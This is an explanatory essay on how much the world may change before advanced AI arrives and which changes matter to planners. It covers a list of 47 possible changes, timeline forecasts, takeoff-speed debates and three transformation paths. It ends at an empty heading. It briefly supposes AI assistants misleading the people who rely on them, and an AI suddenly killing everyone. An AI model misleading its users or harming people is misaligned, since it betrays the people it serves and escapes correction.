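# Will the World Be Substantially Different When Advanced AI Arrives, and Which Changes Matter for Planning?

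## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Anyone who prepares for it, whether by doing safety research, drafting laws or deciding where a charity's money goes, has to assume something about the background conditions, meaning the state of society, technology and institutions when it arrives. For example, people proposing a treaty have to assume which countries will be leading, and people designing safety methods have to guess how engineers will build AI systems. Some planners expect these conditions to change a great deal before advanced AI exists. Others expect a world much like the present one, or think that is the most sensible world to plan for.

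In June 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo published *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, a blog post for the research group AI Impacts. He wrote that people who reason about artificial general intelligence (AGI), many writers' name for advanced AI, tend to imagine it "appearing in a world that is basically like the present". He saw this as a problem because "almost everyone agrees" that the world will probably be different in important ways by then. One remedy, he wrote, is to reason in general terms that hold up whatever happens. He tried another remedy, which was to brainstorm 47 specific changes, from cheaper computing hardware to a world government, that people could check their thinking against.

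A reader on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, asked Kokotajlo why he believed that. By default, the reader assumed that the world would not look "super different" from today's "in strategically relevant ways". (A change is strategically relevant if expecting it should alter what a planner does.) The reader agreed that it might, but saw no strong reason to assume so, and still thought big possible changes were well worth thinking about. Kokotajlo replied that he might have been overconfident, since he had generalized from the people he had talked to, and that he also had "a somewhat low bar for strategic relevance".

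By admitting that he had generalized from acquaintances, Kokotajlo withdrew his claim about what almost everyone thinks. He did not withdraw the claim that the world will change, and the reader had offered no evidence that it would stay the same. The exchange therefore added no evidence about how much will change. His remark about a low bar concerns a separate dispute about which changes count.

### How much will change, and which changes count

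People can agree on everything that will happen and still disagree about which changes matter. Suppose two planners both expect another country to join the United States and China as a major centre of AI research before advanced AI arrives. One works on international agreements, and the change matters a great deal to her because a treaty will need another signature. The other designs methods for inspecting what goes on inside an AI system, and he would do nothing differently. Asked whether the world will differ in strategically relevant ways, she would say yes and he would say no, even though their forecasts are the same.

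Inconsistent wording adds to the confusion. Kokotajlo's one-line summary of the post describes the world as "relevantly different", the post itself uses "importantly different", and the reader doubted only that the world would be "super different". The world could easily differ in relevant ways without being "super different".

Kokotajlo set a low bar for entries. They had to be plausible and probably relevant to AI safety or AI policy, and he erred on the side of inclusion. He then tagged each one by what it might affect: how long advanced AI takes to develop, how hard it is technically to make safe, how easily the people involved can coordinate, how chaotic the world is, or anything else. Almost any war or economic slump makes the world more chaotic, so it is hard to think of a big event that would not qualify.

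A long list with a low bar also makes it very likely that the world will be "different in some relevant way." If each of the 47 changes had only a 5% chance of happening before advanced AI arrives, and the changes were independent, the chance that none of them happens would be 0.95^47, or about 9%, which leaves a 91% chance of at least one. So a person who thinks every entry is unlikely should still agree with Kokotajlo that the world will probably differ. If the bar were higher and only five of the entries counted, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, and the same person should side with the reader. Real changes are not independent (a war makes an economic collapse more likely), and changes that tend to happen together raise the chance that none happens, so 91% is probably too high. Even so, a good part of the disagreement could come from where the bar is set alone.

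Kokotajlo ran into a related effect with a "Generate Future" button that he and Asya Bergal made. It takes a probability for every entry on the list and draws a random future from them. It ignores correlations, and he called it very crude. Once, the futures it generated from his own probabilities seemed "too crazy" to him, and he decided that he had probably been setting the numbers too high across the board. If his probabilities averaged 20%, for example, each future would contain about nine large changes. This is weak evidence on how much will change, but it is interesting because it comes from someone who expected an importantly different world and found that his item-by-item guesses implied more change than he could believe. It is weak because the feeling that a future is too crazy may come from the habit of picturing the present that he had set out to correct.

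### AGI, transformative AI, timelines and takeoff

Definitions of AGI vary in how much human work a system must cover, how good a worker it has to match, and whether its cost matters. The choice of definition affects what counts as background. Kokotajlo's 2020 list of things that might come before *advanced* AGI includes weak AGI, which can learn all the tasks people do but performs them less well than a skilled human; expensive AGI, which is more intelligent than any person but vastly more costly; and slow AGI, which is as intelligent as the smartest humans but much slower to train. Someone with a looser definition would say that AGI had already arrived in those worlds and would count the upheaval that followed as an effect of AGI, whereas Kokotajlo's usage places it among the background conditions.

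Breadth is the hardest part of any such definition to judge. *Views on when AGI comes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that machine-learning systems can be impressive at some abilities without covering the full range. If that is right, people could still disagree about whether a system does *most* intellectual work even after it has passed many tests.

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on the world are as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term describes an AI's effects, while "advanced AI" describes its ability. An advanced AI would not be transformative if its owners kept it locked in a laboratory. A narrower system that automated most of chemistry and biology might be transformative even if it could not run a law firm.

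Much of the writing about how strange the future will be describes the world *after* transformative AI, not the world it arrives in. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, forecasts that superhuman AI would have an enormous impact over the following decade. *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay addressed to animal advocates, argues that no plausible future contains both transformative AI and factory farming, since general intelligence replaces human labour and judgment in every domain. Even if both are correct, the world could still look ordinary the day before transformative AI arrives. The animal advocates' mistake, if it is one, is to assume that today's conditions will continue after it arrives. An argument against that assumption doesn't apply to someone who assumes they will continue only until then.

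Timelines, or estimates of when advanced AI will arrive, are hard to separate from estimates of background conditions, because a longer wait leaves more time for other things to change. Kokotajlo's second way of using his button accounts for this. The user enters the chance of each change over the next five years, generates a future for those years, revises the chances in light of that future, and repeats the process. Kokotajlo used a random number to decide, year by year, whether AGI had arrived. A run that ends in its fourth year will usually contain little besides AGI, while one that lasts forty years will contain many other changes. Background conditions also affect timelines. Kokotajlo noted that if scientific progress stagnated, AI research might slow down, which would leave more time for events such as wars before advanced AGI.

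Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. If takeoff lasts a few weeks, "the world that advanced AI arrives in" is the world of the month before. The phrase is much harder to define if takeoff lasts ten years, because AI would be changing society during the takeoff.

### Three meanings of "arrives"

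Even if everyone agreed on a definition of advanced AI, "arrives" could still refer to the time when the capability first exists anywhere, the time when it is widely used, or the point of no return, after which people can do little to change the outcome.

Whether the world will be substantially different when advanced AI arrives depends partly on which moment counts as its arrival. Suppose a company finishes an advanced AI in January and keeps it on its own servers. The world has hardly changed, and courts, schools and shops work as they did the year before. In March a spy copies the system, rival governments rush to deploy their own versions, and the last realistic chance of an agreement on its use disappears. The world is now somewhat different because governments trust each other less, though an ordinary household would notice nothing. Four years later the world is enormously different.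 The system's successors do most office work, and tax law, universities and the job market have adapted.

If "arrives" has the last of those meanings, wide use, the world will be substantially different almost by definition, since a world in which advanced AI does most office work is not like today's. Whether the world will still resemble today's is therefore worth arguing about only for the time when the capability first exists or for the point of no return.

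The events do not have to come in the order of the example. One country might gain so much control over the chip supply that nobody else has a say in what follows, and the point of no return would come before advanced AI. Institutions might instead keep the power to restrict and withdraw AI systems long after everybody uses them, and the point of no return would come late or never. The time between an advanced system's first existence and its wide use could also vary. Kokotajlo pointed out that an advanced system could become prominent very quickly if plenty of computing hardware is available when the software is finished, whereas a project short of hardware could not immediately copy its system to many machines.

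Which date to use depends on the plan. A team working on safety methods should use the date when the capability first exists, because developers will need the methods by then. A ministry that retrains workers can use the date when the capability is in wide use. For people who hope to influence the overall outcome, the deadline is the point of no return, because later changes can neither help nor hinder them.

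### Predicting continuity and assuming it

The reader who answered Kokotajlo spoke of a "default assumption", which can mean two different things. It can be a prediction that background conditions will be much as they are now, or a working assumption, which is a decision to plan *as if* they will be. A planner can adopt the working assumption while believing the prediction is false.

It can be reasonable to plan for a world like today's while expecting it to change. If each of the 47 changes independently has a 5% chance of happening, there is only a 9% chance that none of them happens. Yet that unchanged world is still more likely than any other single world. A world with a large war and none of the other 46 changes has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95^46, which is less than half of one per cent. The unchanged world is nineteen times as likely as this or any other world with exactly one change.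 Somebody who had to plan for just one world, and had no idea which mistakes would be serious, could sensibly pick the present while being 91% sure that it was wrong in some respect. Nearcasting, the practice of answering strategic questions as though transformative AI will arrive in a world otherwise similar to today's, assumes continuity in roughly this way.

The argument depends heavily on the planner not knowing how much damage a change would do or how much effort a precaution would take. If a war would wreck the plan and an easy precaution would save it, a 5% chance of war may well justify the precaution, however likely the unchanged world is. The argument also depends on every change being improbable. Once a change becomes more likely than not, the most probable world includes it, and the argument no longer justifies planning on an unchanged world.

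The reader's comment fits the working assumption a little better than the prediction, because the reader grants that the world may turn out very different and wants others to think about big changes. Still, "the world won't be super different" is phrased as a forecast, so the comment can be read either way. Kokotajlo's original complaint seems to have been about something less deliberate than either. People who picture AGI in a world like the present often haven't decided anything and are picturing the present because it is what comes to mind.

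People don't check assumptions they haven't noticed making. CSBA, an American defence think tank, urges strategists to make their underlying assumptions explicit and stress-test them periodically, because a strategy is more likely to succeed if its assumptions are more realistic. Realism is the right test for continuity as a prediction, and evidence about wars, technologies or public opinion can count directly against it. Continuity as a working assumption needs a different test, because its users may already accept that it is unrealistic. A critic has to do more than tell them that the world will change. The critic has to name a change and show that planners who expected it would act differently and get better results.

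## Changes that come with the passing of years

Wars break out, governments fall and people invent new technologies whether or not anyone is about to build advanced AI. The longer advanced AI takes to arrive, the more of these events are likely to happen first. Diplomats drafting a treaty in 1985 would have been right to assume that the Soviet Union, one of the most important signatories, would still exist in 1987, but wrong to assume the same about 1995, because it dissolved in 1991.

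The simplest reason to expect advanced AI to arrive in a different world is that the world will keep changing in the years before it arrives. This argument doesn't require a theory of how AI affects society, but it does require estimates of how often important changes occur and how long advanced AI will take to arrive. Forecasters disagree about the arrival date by decades.

### What is on Kokotajlo's list

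Kokotajlo's list of 47 possibilities is a convenient source of candidate changes. He compiled it by brainstorming, asking other people, and reading lists, including Wikipedia's list of emerging technologies and a list of projects at DARPA, the American military's research agency. He sorted the entries into loose groups only afterwards.

| Group | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to AI | 8 | cheaper computing hardware, chip-making in fewer places |
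| Technical tools | 7 | better forecasting, tools for inspecting AI systems |
| Human effectiveness | 8 | genetic enhancement, global economic collapse |
| Attitudes toward AGI | 5 | more public attention, new ideologies |
| Precursors to AGI | 8 | brain scanning, weak AGI |
| Shifts in the balance of power | 11 | large wars, a world government |

Each of the 47 entries has codes for what it might affect. The policy code, which includes coordination, appears on 40 entries, chaos on 36, timelines on 31, miscellaneous on 29 and technical safety on 23. Two more entries have the code ALN, which the key doesn't explain and which probably stands for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Kokotajlo counted chaos as relevant partly because a chaotic world favours flexible long-term strategies over those that depend on specific predictions.

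The codes are one person's quick guesses, but they bear on the argument from elapsed time. Six entries describe upheavals that could come in any decade: a global economic collapse, a global catastrophe, the destruction of a strategically important place, a large war, a civil war or change of regime in a major country, and the formation of a world government. All six have the chaos code, five have the policy code, and none has the technical safety code. So even by Kokotajlo's own tagging, the upheavals that could come as years pass are mostly a problem for people who work on policy.

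Ideological change is an exception. Kokotajlo noted that radical ideologies such as communism and fascism have swept entire nations within about a decade, and he also gave this entry the technical safety code. One of his examples is that people might come to see it as inhumane to contain an AI system to limit its effects on the world. Safety researchers who had spent ten years on containment methods might then not be allowed to use them.

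### Genetic enhancement and brain scanning

Two of the entries describe technologies that could transform the world without any help from advanced AI.

The first of these changes involves genetic engineering, human cloning and iterated embryo selection. In ordinary embryo selection, parents using in vitro fertilisation choose among a few embryos based on their genes. The iterated version would grow egg and sperm cells from the stem cells of the chosen embryos, combine them into new embryos and select again, fitting many generations of selection into a few years of laboratory work. Kokotajlo thought dramatic changes in ability could have a large impact even if they reached only a small fraction of people. They might speed up research, particularly the kind that depends more on genius than on money, and might also increase the number of people able to cause great harm.

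Parts of this technology exist. When Kokotajlo wrote, scientists had already cloned large mammals, and in 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui had announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, aiming for HIV resistance rather than greater ability. By 2025, American companies were selling tests that rank a couple's embryos by predicted intelligence. The iterated version is further off. Scientists have grown working eggs and sperm from mouse stem cells, but by 2025 they had not done so from human ones.

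Even if genetic enhancement were perfected today, it would take a generation to matter because the children would have to grow up. A child whose parents chose the embryo in 2026 would turn 23 in 2050. Genetic enhancement is therefore nearly irrelevant for anyone who expects advanced AI within fifteen years, but could be very important for those who expect it in fifty. Drugs that improve thinking would not have this delay, but Kokotajlo knew of none that had substantially sped up any field of science.

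Brain scanning matters because it could lead to brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain detailed enough to think as that person does. An emulation would be a form of AGI, and Kokotajlo expected that reaching AGI this way would change which technical safety work is relevant and make timelines easier to predict. Emulation requires a very high-resolution scan, a good understanding of how individual neurons work, and enough computing power to run the simulation.

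Brain scanning has advanced faster than the understanding of how brains work. By 2019 researchers had mapped every connection in the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons. As of April 2020, to Kokotajlo's knowledge, nobody understood those neurons well enough to simulate the worm's behaviour accurately. Progress since then has been in scanning, the requirement that was already furthest along. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring map leaves out much of what a simulation needs, such as how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with experience.

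### How the length of the wait changes the odds

A simple formula shows how much the wait matters. Suppose that relevant changes arrive at a total rate of *H* per year and that advanced AI arrives at a rate of *a* per year. If both rates are constant and independent, the chance that neither has happened by time *t* is e^(−(H+a)t). The chance that a change then happens in the next short interval d*t* is *H* d*t*. Multiplying the two and adding up over all possible times gives the chance that some change comes before advanced AI:

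∫₀^∞ H e^(−(H+a)t) dt = H / (H + a)

The chance that the change arrives before advanced AI is the change's rate of arrival divided by the sum of the two rates.

Published forecasts usually give a median date, which must be converted to a rate for use in the formula. Something that arrives at a constant rate *a* has a 50% chance of arriving within (ln 2)/*a* years, so a median wait of *m* years means *a* is about 0.693/*m*.

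If ten relevant changes each have a rate of 2% a year, *H* is 0.2. With a median wait of 4 years for advanced AI, *a* is about 0.173, and the chance that at least one change comes first is 0.2/0.373, or about 54%. With a median wait of 24 years, *a* is about 0.029 and the chance is about 87%. These numbers are illustrative, and the 2% is not based on any historical count of wars or inventions.

The difference is larger for any one change. A change with a rate of 2% a year, such as a large war, has about a 10% chance of happening before advanced AI arrives if the median wait is 4 years, and about a 41% chance if it is 24. A planner should expect about one of the ten changes with the shorter wait and about four with the longer one. It is therefore fairly safe to assume in both cases that something will have changed, but the chance of any particular change depends heavily on timelines.

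The choice of which changes to count matters just as much. If only two of the ten would affect a given plan, *H* falls to 0.04, and the chance that one of them comes first is about 19% for the shorter wait and 58% for the longer one. Few relevant changes and a long wait can give a planner nearly the same odds as many relevant changes and a short wait.

Neither assumption behind the formula is quite true. The rates of other changes aren't all constant. For example, genetic enhancement has almost no effect on research for two decades, but its effect could then climb. The rate for AI isn't constant either. A constant rate with a median of 24 years leaves a sizeable chance that AI arrives in the first few years, before much else has happened. If AI were certain to arrive in exactly 24 years, the chance of at least one earlier change would be about 99%. If it were certain to arrive in exactly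 4 years, the chance would be 55%, almost the same as the formula gives for a median of 4 years.

Many changes can't be treated as independent of the wait for advanced AI because they also affect how long it lasts. A slump in science, for example, would slow AI research. Kokotajlo pointed out that such a slump would make the *events* on his list, but not the *technologies*, more likely to precede advanced AGI. Brain scanning depends on research in a way that wars and revolutions don't, so a slump that delayed AI by twenty years might delay brain scanning by twenty years too. A long wait is therefore a stronger reason to expect political upheaval before AI than to expect new inventions, at least when the wait is long because all research is slow.

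### Why a long list proves little

If the 47 entries are independent, raising the chance of each from 5% to 10% raises the chance that at least one happens from 91% to 99.3% (1 − 0.9^47). The probability is this high because the list is long, whether or not any entry should change a plan.

The length of a list also depends partly on how its author divides things up. Kokotajlo's single entry for global catastrophe has six examples, among them a nuclear exchange, a pandemic and a solar storm that knocks out the world's electricity. Someone might give that entry 10%. If the six examples were separate entries, the same person might well give each of them 10%, since that is a natural figure for something unlikely. The implied chance of at least one catastrophe would then rise to 47%, even though nothing about the world had changed.

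Some of the entries also cover opposite outcomes. One is that computing hardware improves at least as fast as Moore's Law, the historical trend of chips becoming steadily more powerful, and the next is that it improves substantially more slowly. Another is that investment in AGI changes, upwards or downwards. Such entries are useful reminders to think about both possibilities, but they are very weak evidence that the world will differ from today's, because some of them would come true in almost any future.

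The argument would be better if it started from a few changes that a particular plan depends on and looked for evidence of how often each one happens. Kokotajlo's list has little such evidence. One exception is a claim he cites that an earthquake of magnitude 8.0 or greater has a 2% chance of striking San Francisco by 2044. That is less than 0.1% a year, far below the 2% a year in the example above.

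### How long the wait is likely to be

The shortest prominent timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its main milestone close to advanced AI is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a higher standard than advanced AI has to meet. The group also forecasts an earlier milestone, Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

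The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved much earlier during 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. In November, thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time* quoted a newer forecast in which all the forecasters expected an AI able to take over AI research in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. The biggest reason for the change was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Thezvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

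The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, reports far longer timelines. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, is on sale, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. Respondents forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the median expert expected a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, with a median date of 2050. The corresponding median date for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, was 2047.

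On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, about 1,800 people have answered *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which Anthony posted in 2020. A copy of the question on Manifold, another forecasting site, gives part of the definition. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test, exchanging text, images and audio with judges who are trying to identify it as a machine, and must meet other criteria. In October 2025, the central estimate was June 2033, with a range from 2028 to 2045. Longterm Wiki recorded an estimate of September 2032 in March 2026, and Metaculus's list of questions showed October 2032 in July.

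AI Impacts also surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports the latest round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2016 survey, that date was 2061. When asked in the latest round when every *occupation* would be automatable, however, the researchers gave a 50% date of 2098. The two questions sound almost alike, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

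The table puts each median into the formula, counting from late 2026 and keeping the ten illustrative changes at 2% a year.

| Forecast | Central date | Chance that a change comes first |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, quoted by thezvi: TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | 18–35% |
| Anthony's Metaculus question: general AI system | October 2032 | 63% |
| AI Impacts survey, reported by Portfolio: every task | 2042 | 82% |
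| Forecasting Research Institute, experts: AGI | 2050 | 87% |
| AI Impacts survey, reported by Portfolio: every occupation | 2098 | 95% |

If the first row is right, elapsed time is a weak reason to expect a different world. Each of the ten changes has only about a 3% chance of happening before TED-AI arrives, so a planner could reasonably ignore most of them unless the damage would be severe. In the row for the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, each change has about a 41% chance, and ignoring all ten would be reckless. The 87% is probably a little low, because the experts put less weight on the next few years than a constant rate does and give a 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century that AGI exists.

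The rows measure different things, however. A system could meet the AI Futures Project's definition in a laboratory years before it was cheap enough to meet the Forecasting Research Institute's, and more years might pass before most of a panel agreed that it had. Some of the gap between 2028 and 2050 therefore comes from the different definitions. It is hard to say how much, but the share could be large, since a change of wording can move the same survey's answer by 56 years.

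Recent experience counts against the longest forecasts. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR had already reported a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. But forecasters who underestimate the next 18 months of progress could still be right about 2050, since the last few abilities may be much harder to automate than the first.

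Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the opposite complaint about the shortest forecasts. They rely on tests that a computer can mark right or wrong, and he argues that real work is messier. He writes that, according to internal OpenAI data, the length of real research tasks its systems could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If he is right, advanced AI will take longer to arrive than the first row of the table suggests, but four months of slower growth isn't enough to show whether the difference is two years or twenty.

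In August the AI Futures Project clarified that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, for example without governments stepping in to slow it down. But the changes that the argument from elapsed time is about include events such as a war that destroys chip factories or a new government that bans large training runs. Because the forecast sets such events aside, it isn't evidence that they are unlikely to come first. The 18–35% in the table is the chance of an early change if nothing slows AI down. Anyone who thinks a serious slowdown is likely should expect a longer wait and a more altered world when advanced AI arrives.

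## Changes that weaker AI systems bring first

Someone who expects advanced AI within two years has little reason to expect a large war or a world government first, but could still expect weaker AI systems to change the world before then. Systems too weak to count as advanced AI might replace many office workers, swing elections or speed up research. A large change of this kind is called an early transformation. It could happen even in a short time, but only if the weaker systems are useful and people adopt them quickly.

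The argument for expecting early transformations starts from the premise that AI's abilities improve gradually. If they do, developers will build systems almost as good as advanced AI before they build advanced AI. Those systems will be valuable enough that companies, armies and political campaigns will use them, and that use will change how people work and who holds power before advanced AI arrives.

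The argument can fail at any step. AI abilities might improve suddenly instead of gradually. A system that is almost good enough might still be of little use, like a self-driving car whose owner has to watch the road constantly. A useful system might spread too slowly. If it appears two years before advanced AI and hospitals need five years to adopt it, hospitals will have changed little when advanced AI arrives. And a product that everybody uses may still make no difference to a particular plan.

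### Christiano's slow takeoff

The best-known version of the argument is in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), a blog post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He defined slow takeoff by the growth of world output, the value of everything the world's economy produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling.

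World output takes about 23 years to double at recent growth rates of about 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, nearly twice what China averaged in its fastest decades, and doubling in one year requires 100%. So Christiano was predicting several years of unprecedented growth, followed by even faster growth.

The term "slow takeoff" is confusing. AI Impacts compares Christiano's definition with those in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. A takeoff that Christiano would call slow could easily be moderate by Bostrom's definition.

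Christiano reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will make a slightly worse AGI before anyone makes AGI. He expected the slightly worse one to bring almost as much growth and military strength. He thought history mostly supported this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. (A bomb with slightly too little uranium produces no nuclear explosion at all.)

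If Christiano is right, people planning for AGI should expect a strange world. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* summarizes a 2021 debate between him and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defends fast takeoff. Christiano expects that by the time AGI arrives, AI will already have had a major impact on society and the economy will have been growing wildly for several years. A treaty negotiator would then probably deal with governments that had years of experience with powerful AI. If AGI is instead a sudden change of phase, as the opposing view holds, the negotiator would deal with governments much like today's.

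However, Christiano's definition doesn't mention AGI, so a slow takeoff doesn't guarantee a changed world when AGI arrives. Suppose a company finishes an advanced AI in 2030. Building robots and power stations takes time, so world output doubles between 2030 and 2034, and then doubles again in 2035. This is a slow takeoff by the definition, yet the world of 2030 was ordinary. To get a prediction about background conditions, one has to add that *weaker* systems will cause the four-year doubling. (World output is also a poor measure of strategic relevance, since politics or warfare can change a great deal while output barely moves.)

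Even when weaker systems cause the doubling, most of the change can come late. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a simple model in which AI can replace human workers perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table applies this model with human output fixed at 100.

| Years before AI output equals human output | AI output | Total output | Growth over the next year |
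|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 7.1% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 20% |
| 1 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 50% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles over the four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would take it past double, so the takeoff is slow. But three years before AI output equals human output, AI makes up less than 4% of the economy, and a planner could easily conclude that nothing much was happening. If the point of no return came then, the world would still be fairly normal, despite the slow takeoff.

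### How defenders of fast takeoff answer

Defenders of fast takeoff doubt that a system slightly worse than AGI would be nearly as useful as AGI. They often point out that humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, but only humans have built cities and rockets. If the last systems before AGI are like chimpanzees, few people will have much use for them, and the world will look ordinary until AGI arrives.

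Christiano considered the comparison between chimpanzees and humans the best argument for fast takeoff, but still a weak one. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas AI companies try to make every system as useful as they can. His reply looks stronger now than it did in 2018, because systems that fall short of advanced AI already write most of the new code at Anthropic. That makes them much more useful than we would expect from the comparison.

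Another argument for fast takeoff is that AI progress may have no bottleneck that takes long to remove. Defenders of a smooth takeoff tend to say that if a single discovery removed one obstacle to far more capable AI, something else would then hold progress back. *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that this can't be true of every ingredient, so a smooth takeoff needs at least one bottleneck that people can only remove slowly. If the world already has plenty of chips and data, and advanced AI is missing only one idea, a small team that finds the idea might go from a mediocre system to a superhuman one very quickly.

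The essay is right that gradual progress needs a cause. But if advanced AI comes from doing more of what companies do now, the years it takes to build chip factories and the weeks or months it takes to run large experiments are obvious candidates. The essay's argument is much stronger if present methods stall and a new idea replaces them.

Yudkowsky has said that economic growth will probably stay at about 5% a year until an AI system suddenly kills everyone. If so, nobody will observe a one-year doubling of output that people brought about, so Christiano's test can't give a useful answer.

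Short timelines also make slow takeoff less likely, because they leave less time for world output to double over four years first. If superhuman AI were going to double world output during 2031, a slow takeoff would need output to grow by about 19% a year from roughly now until then, which is far faster than it is growing. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's dates should therefore expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, unless the economy takes several years to make full use of the best systems.

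A model by the researcher Tom Davidson falls between these views. According to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being *able* to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. An employer that began reorganising at the 20% mark and needed three years would finish only around the time AI could do every job. The steady climb in AI's abilities would therefore give people some warning, but the world may still not change in time.

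### Forethought's three paths

Christiano's definition measures how fast the economy grows but doesn't specify what will have changed. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) discusses which changes will come first. It is by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world could handle the arrival of very powerful AI. The article describes three illustrative paths and gives no probabilities for them.

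On the silent intelligence explosion path, AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough lets AI systems improve AI very rapidly. AGI then arrives in a world much like today's, where the institutions that make the important decisions haven't changed drastically. In that case, Forethought would prioritize preparing to automate safety research, and perhaps preparing for a coordinated slowdown. Most other problems could wait until superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) could help with them.

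On the turbocharged economy path, AI systems take on increasingly ambitious tasks across many industries. Some people become enormously rich while many others lose their jobs. Research speeds up in every field but still needs humans, and society learns by trial and error how to live with AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The intelligence explosion begins only later. By the time companies can build AGI, AI is a much bigger political issue, governments may be struggling to keep up with industry, and different groups may be in power. A planner on this path has reason to work on laws for AI agents and on keeping power from becoming too concentrated.

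In Forethought's third path, "epistemics first", AI first changes how people find things out, make decisions and coordinate. It is built into the platforms where people get their information. If this goes well, leaders who use the right systems will understand their situation better than anyone can today, and agreements that now look hopeless might become feasible. If it goes badly, AI assistants will mislead many of the people who rely on them. On this path, Forethought would prepare for ambitious coordination and put less effort into plans that depend on how committees and governments make decisions now.

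The difference matters, for example, to someone planning how to monitor large AI training runs. On the silent path, they could design the plan for existing regulators. On the turbocharged path, those regulators might have lost their authority or be overwhelmed with other AI problems. If epistemics came first, AI systems might do most of the monitoring, and the planner would do better to work out how rival countries could trust the results.

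The paths can also overlap. An AI company could automate its own research while its products change how voters get their news, so a planner shouldn't treat the three as a complete set of possibilities. They are more useful for checking whether a plan implicitly depends on one of them. Lizka, who co-wrote the Forethought article, argued in a companion post that if people prepare for today's world with AGI added, most of their work could be nearly worthless if earlier AI systems have changed the world by then.

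Forethought gives three reasons for expecting early transformations: present systems seem close to the kind that could cause them, technology seldom advances in large jumps, and people can adopt a product suddenly once it becomes good enough. It also discusses the case for concentrating on the silent path anyway, and doesn't find it very compelling. The three reasons are reasonable grounds for taking early transformation seriously, but none shows that the transformation will be finished before AGI arrives.

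### Why people might be able to change the order

Whether a change comes early depends only partly on whether it is technically possible. Forethought lists other factors, including how much money and attention the technology attracts, how long people take to adopt it, and whether anyone is deliberately pushing it. Funders and governments can influence all of these.

A tool that helps legislators check the claims in a long report might need no breakthrough, only a team to build it and some evidence that it can be trusted. A charity could fund both, and could plausibly bring the tool forward by a year or two. It could do very little to slow AI research, which some of the world's richest companies already back. Forethought recommends such selective acceleration if the silent path is fairly likely but still avoidable. People would then be better able to coordinate by the time they face superintelligent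 AI.

The tool would have to be of little use for building superintelligence. A system that helps legislators weigh evidence might also help AI researchers do so, in which case both changes would come sooner and their order might stay the same. Forethought therefore favours technologies that are peripheral to progress towards superintelligence.

Getting a technology early also isn't always good. A reader of Lizka's post worried that a government with authoritarian leanings might get the best strategic tools first and secretly use them to make its power permanent. Lizka agreed that it matters who gets the tools, as well as what they do. Another commenter pointed out that checking whether a proposal concentrates power is often easier than devising such a proposal, which helps defenders. But defenders can't check a proposal that the government keeps secret.

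### What persuasive AI can do and what it has changed

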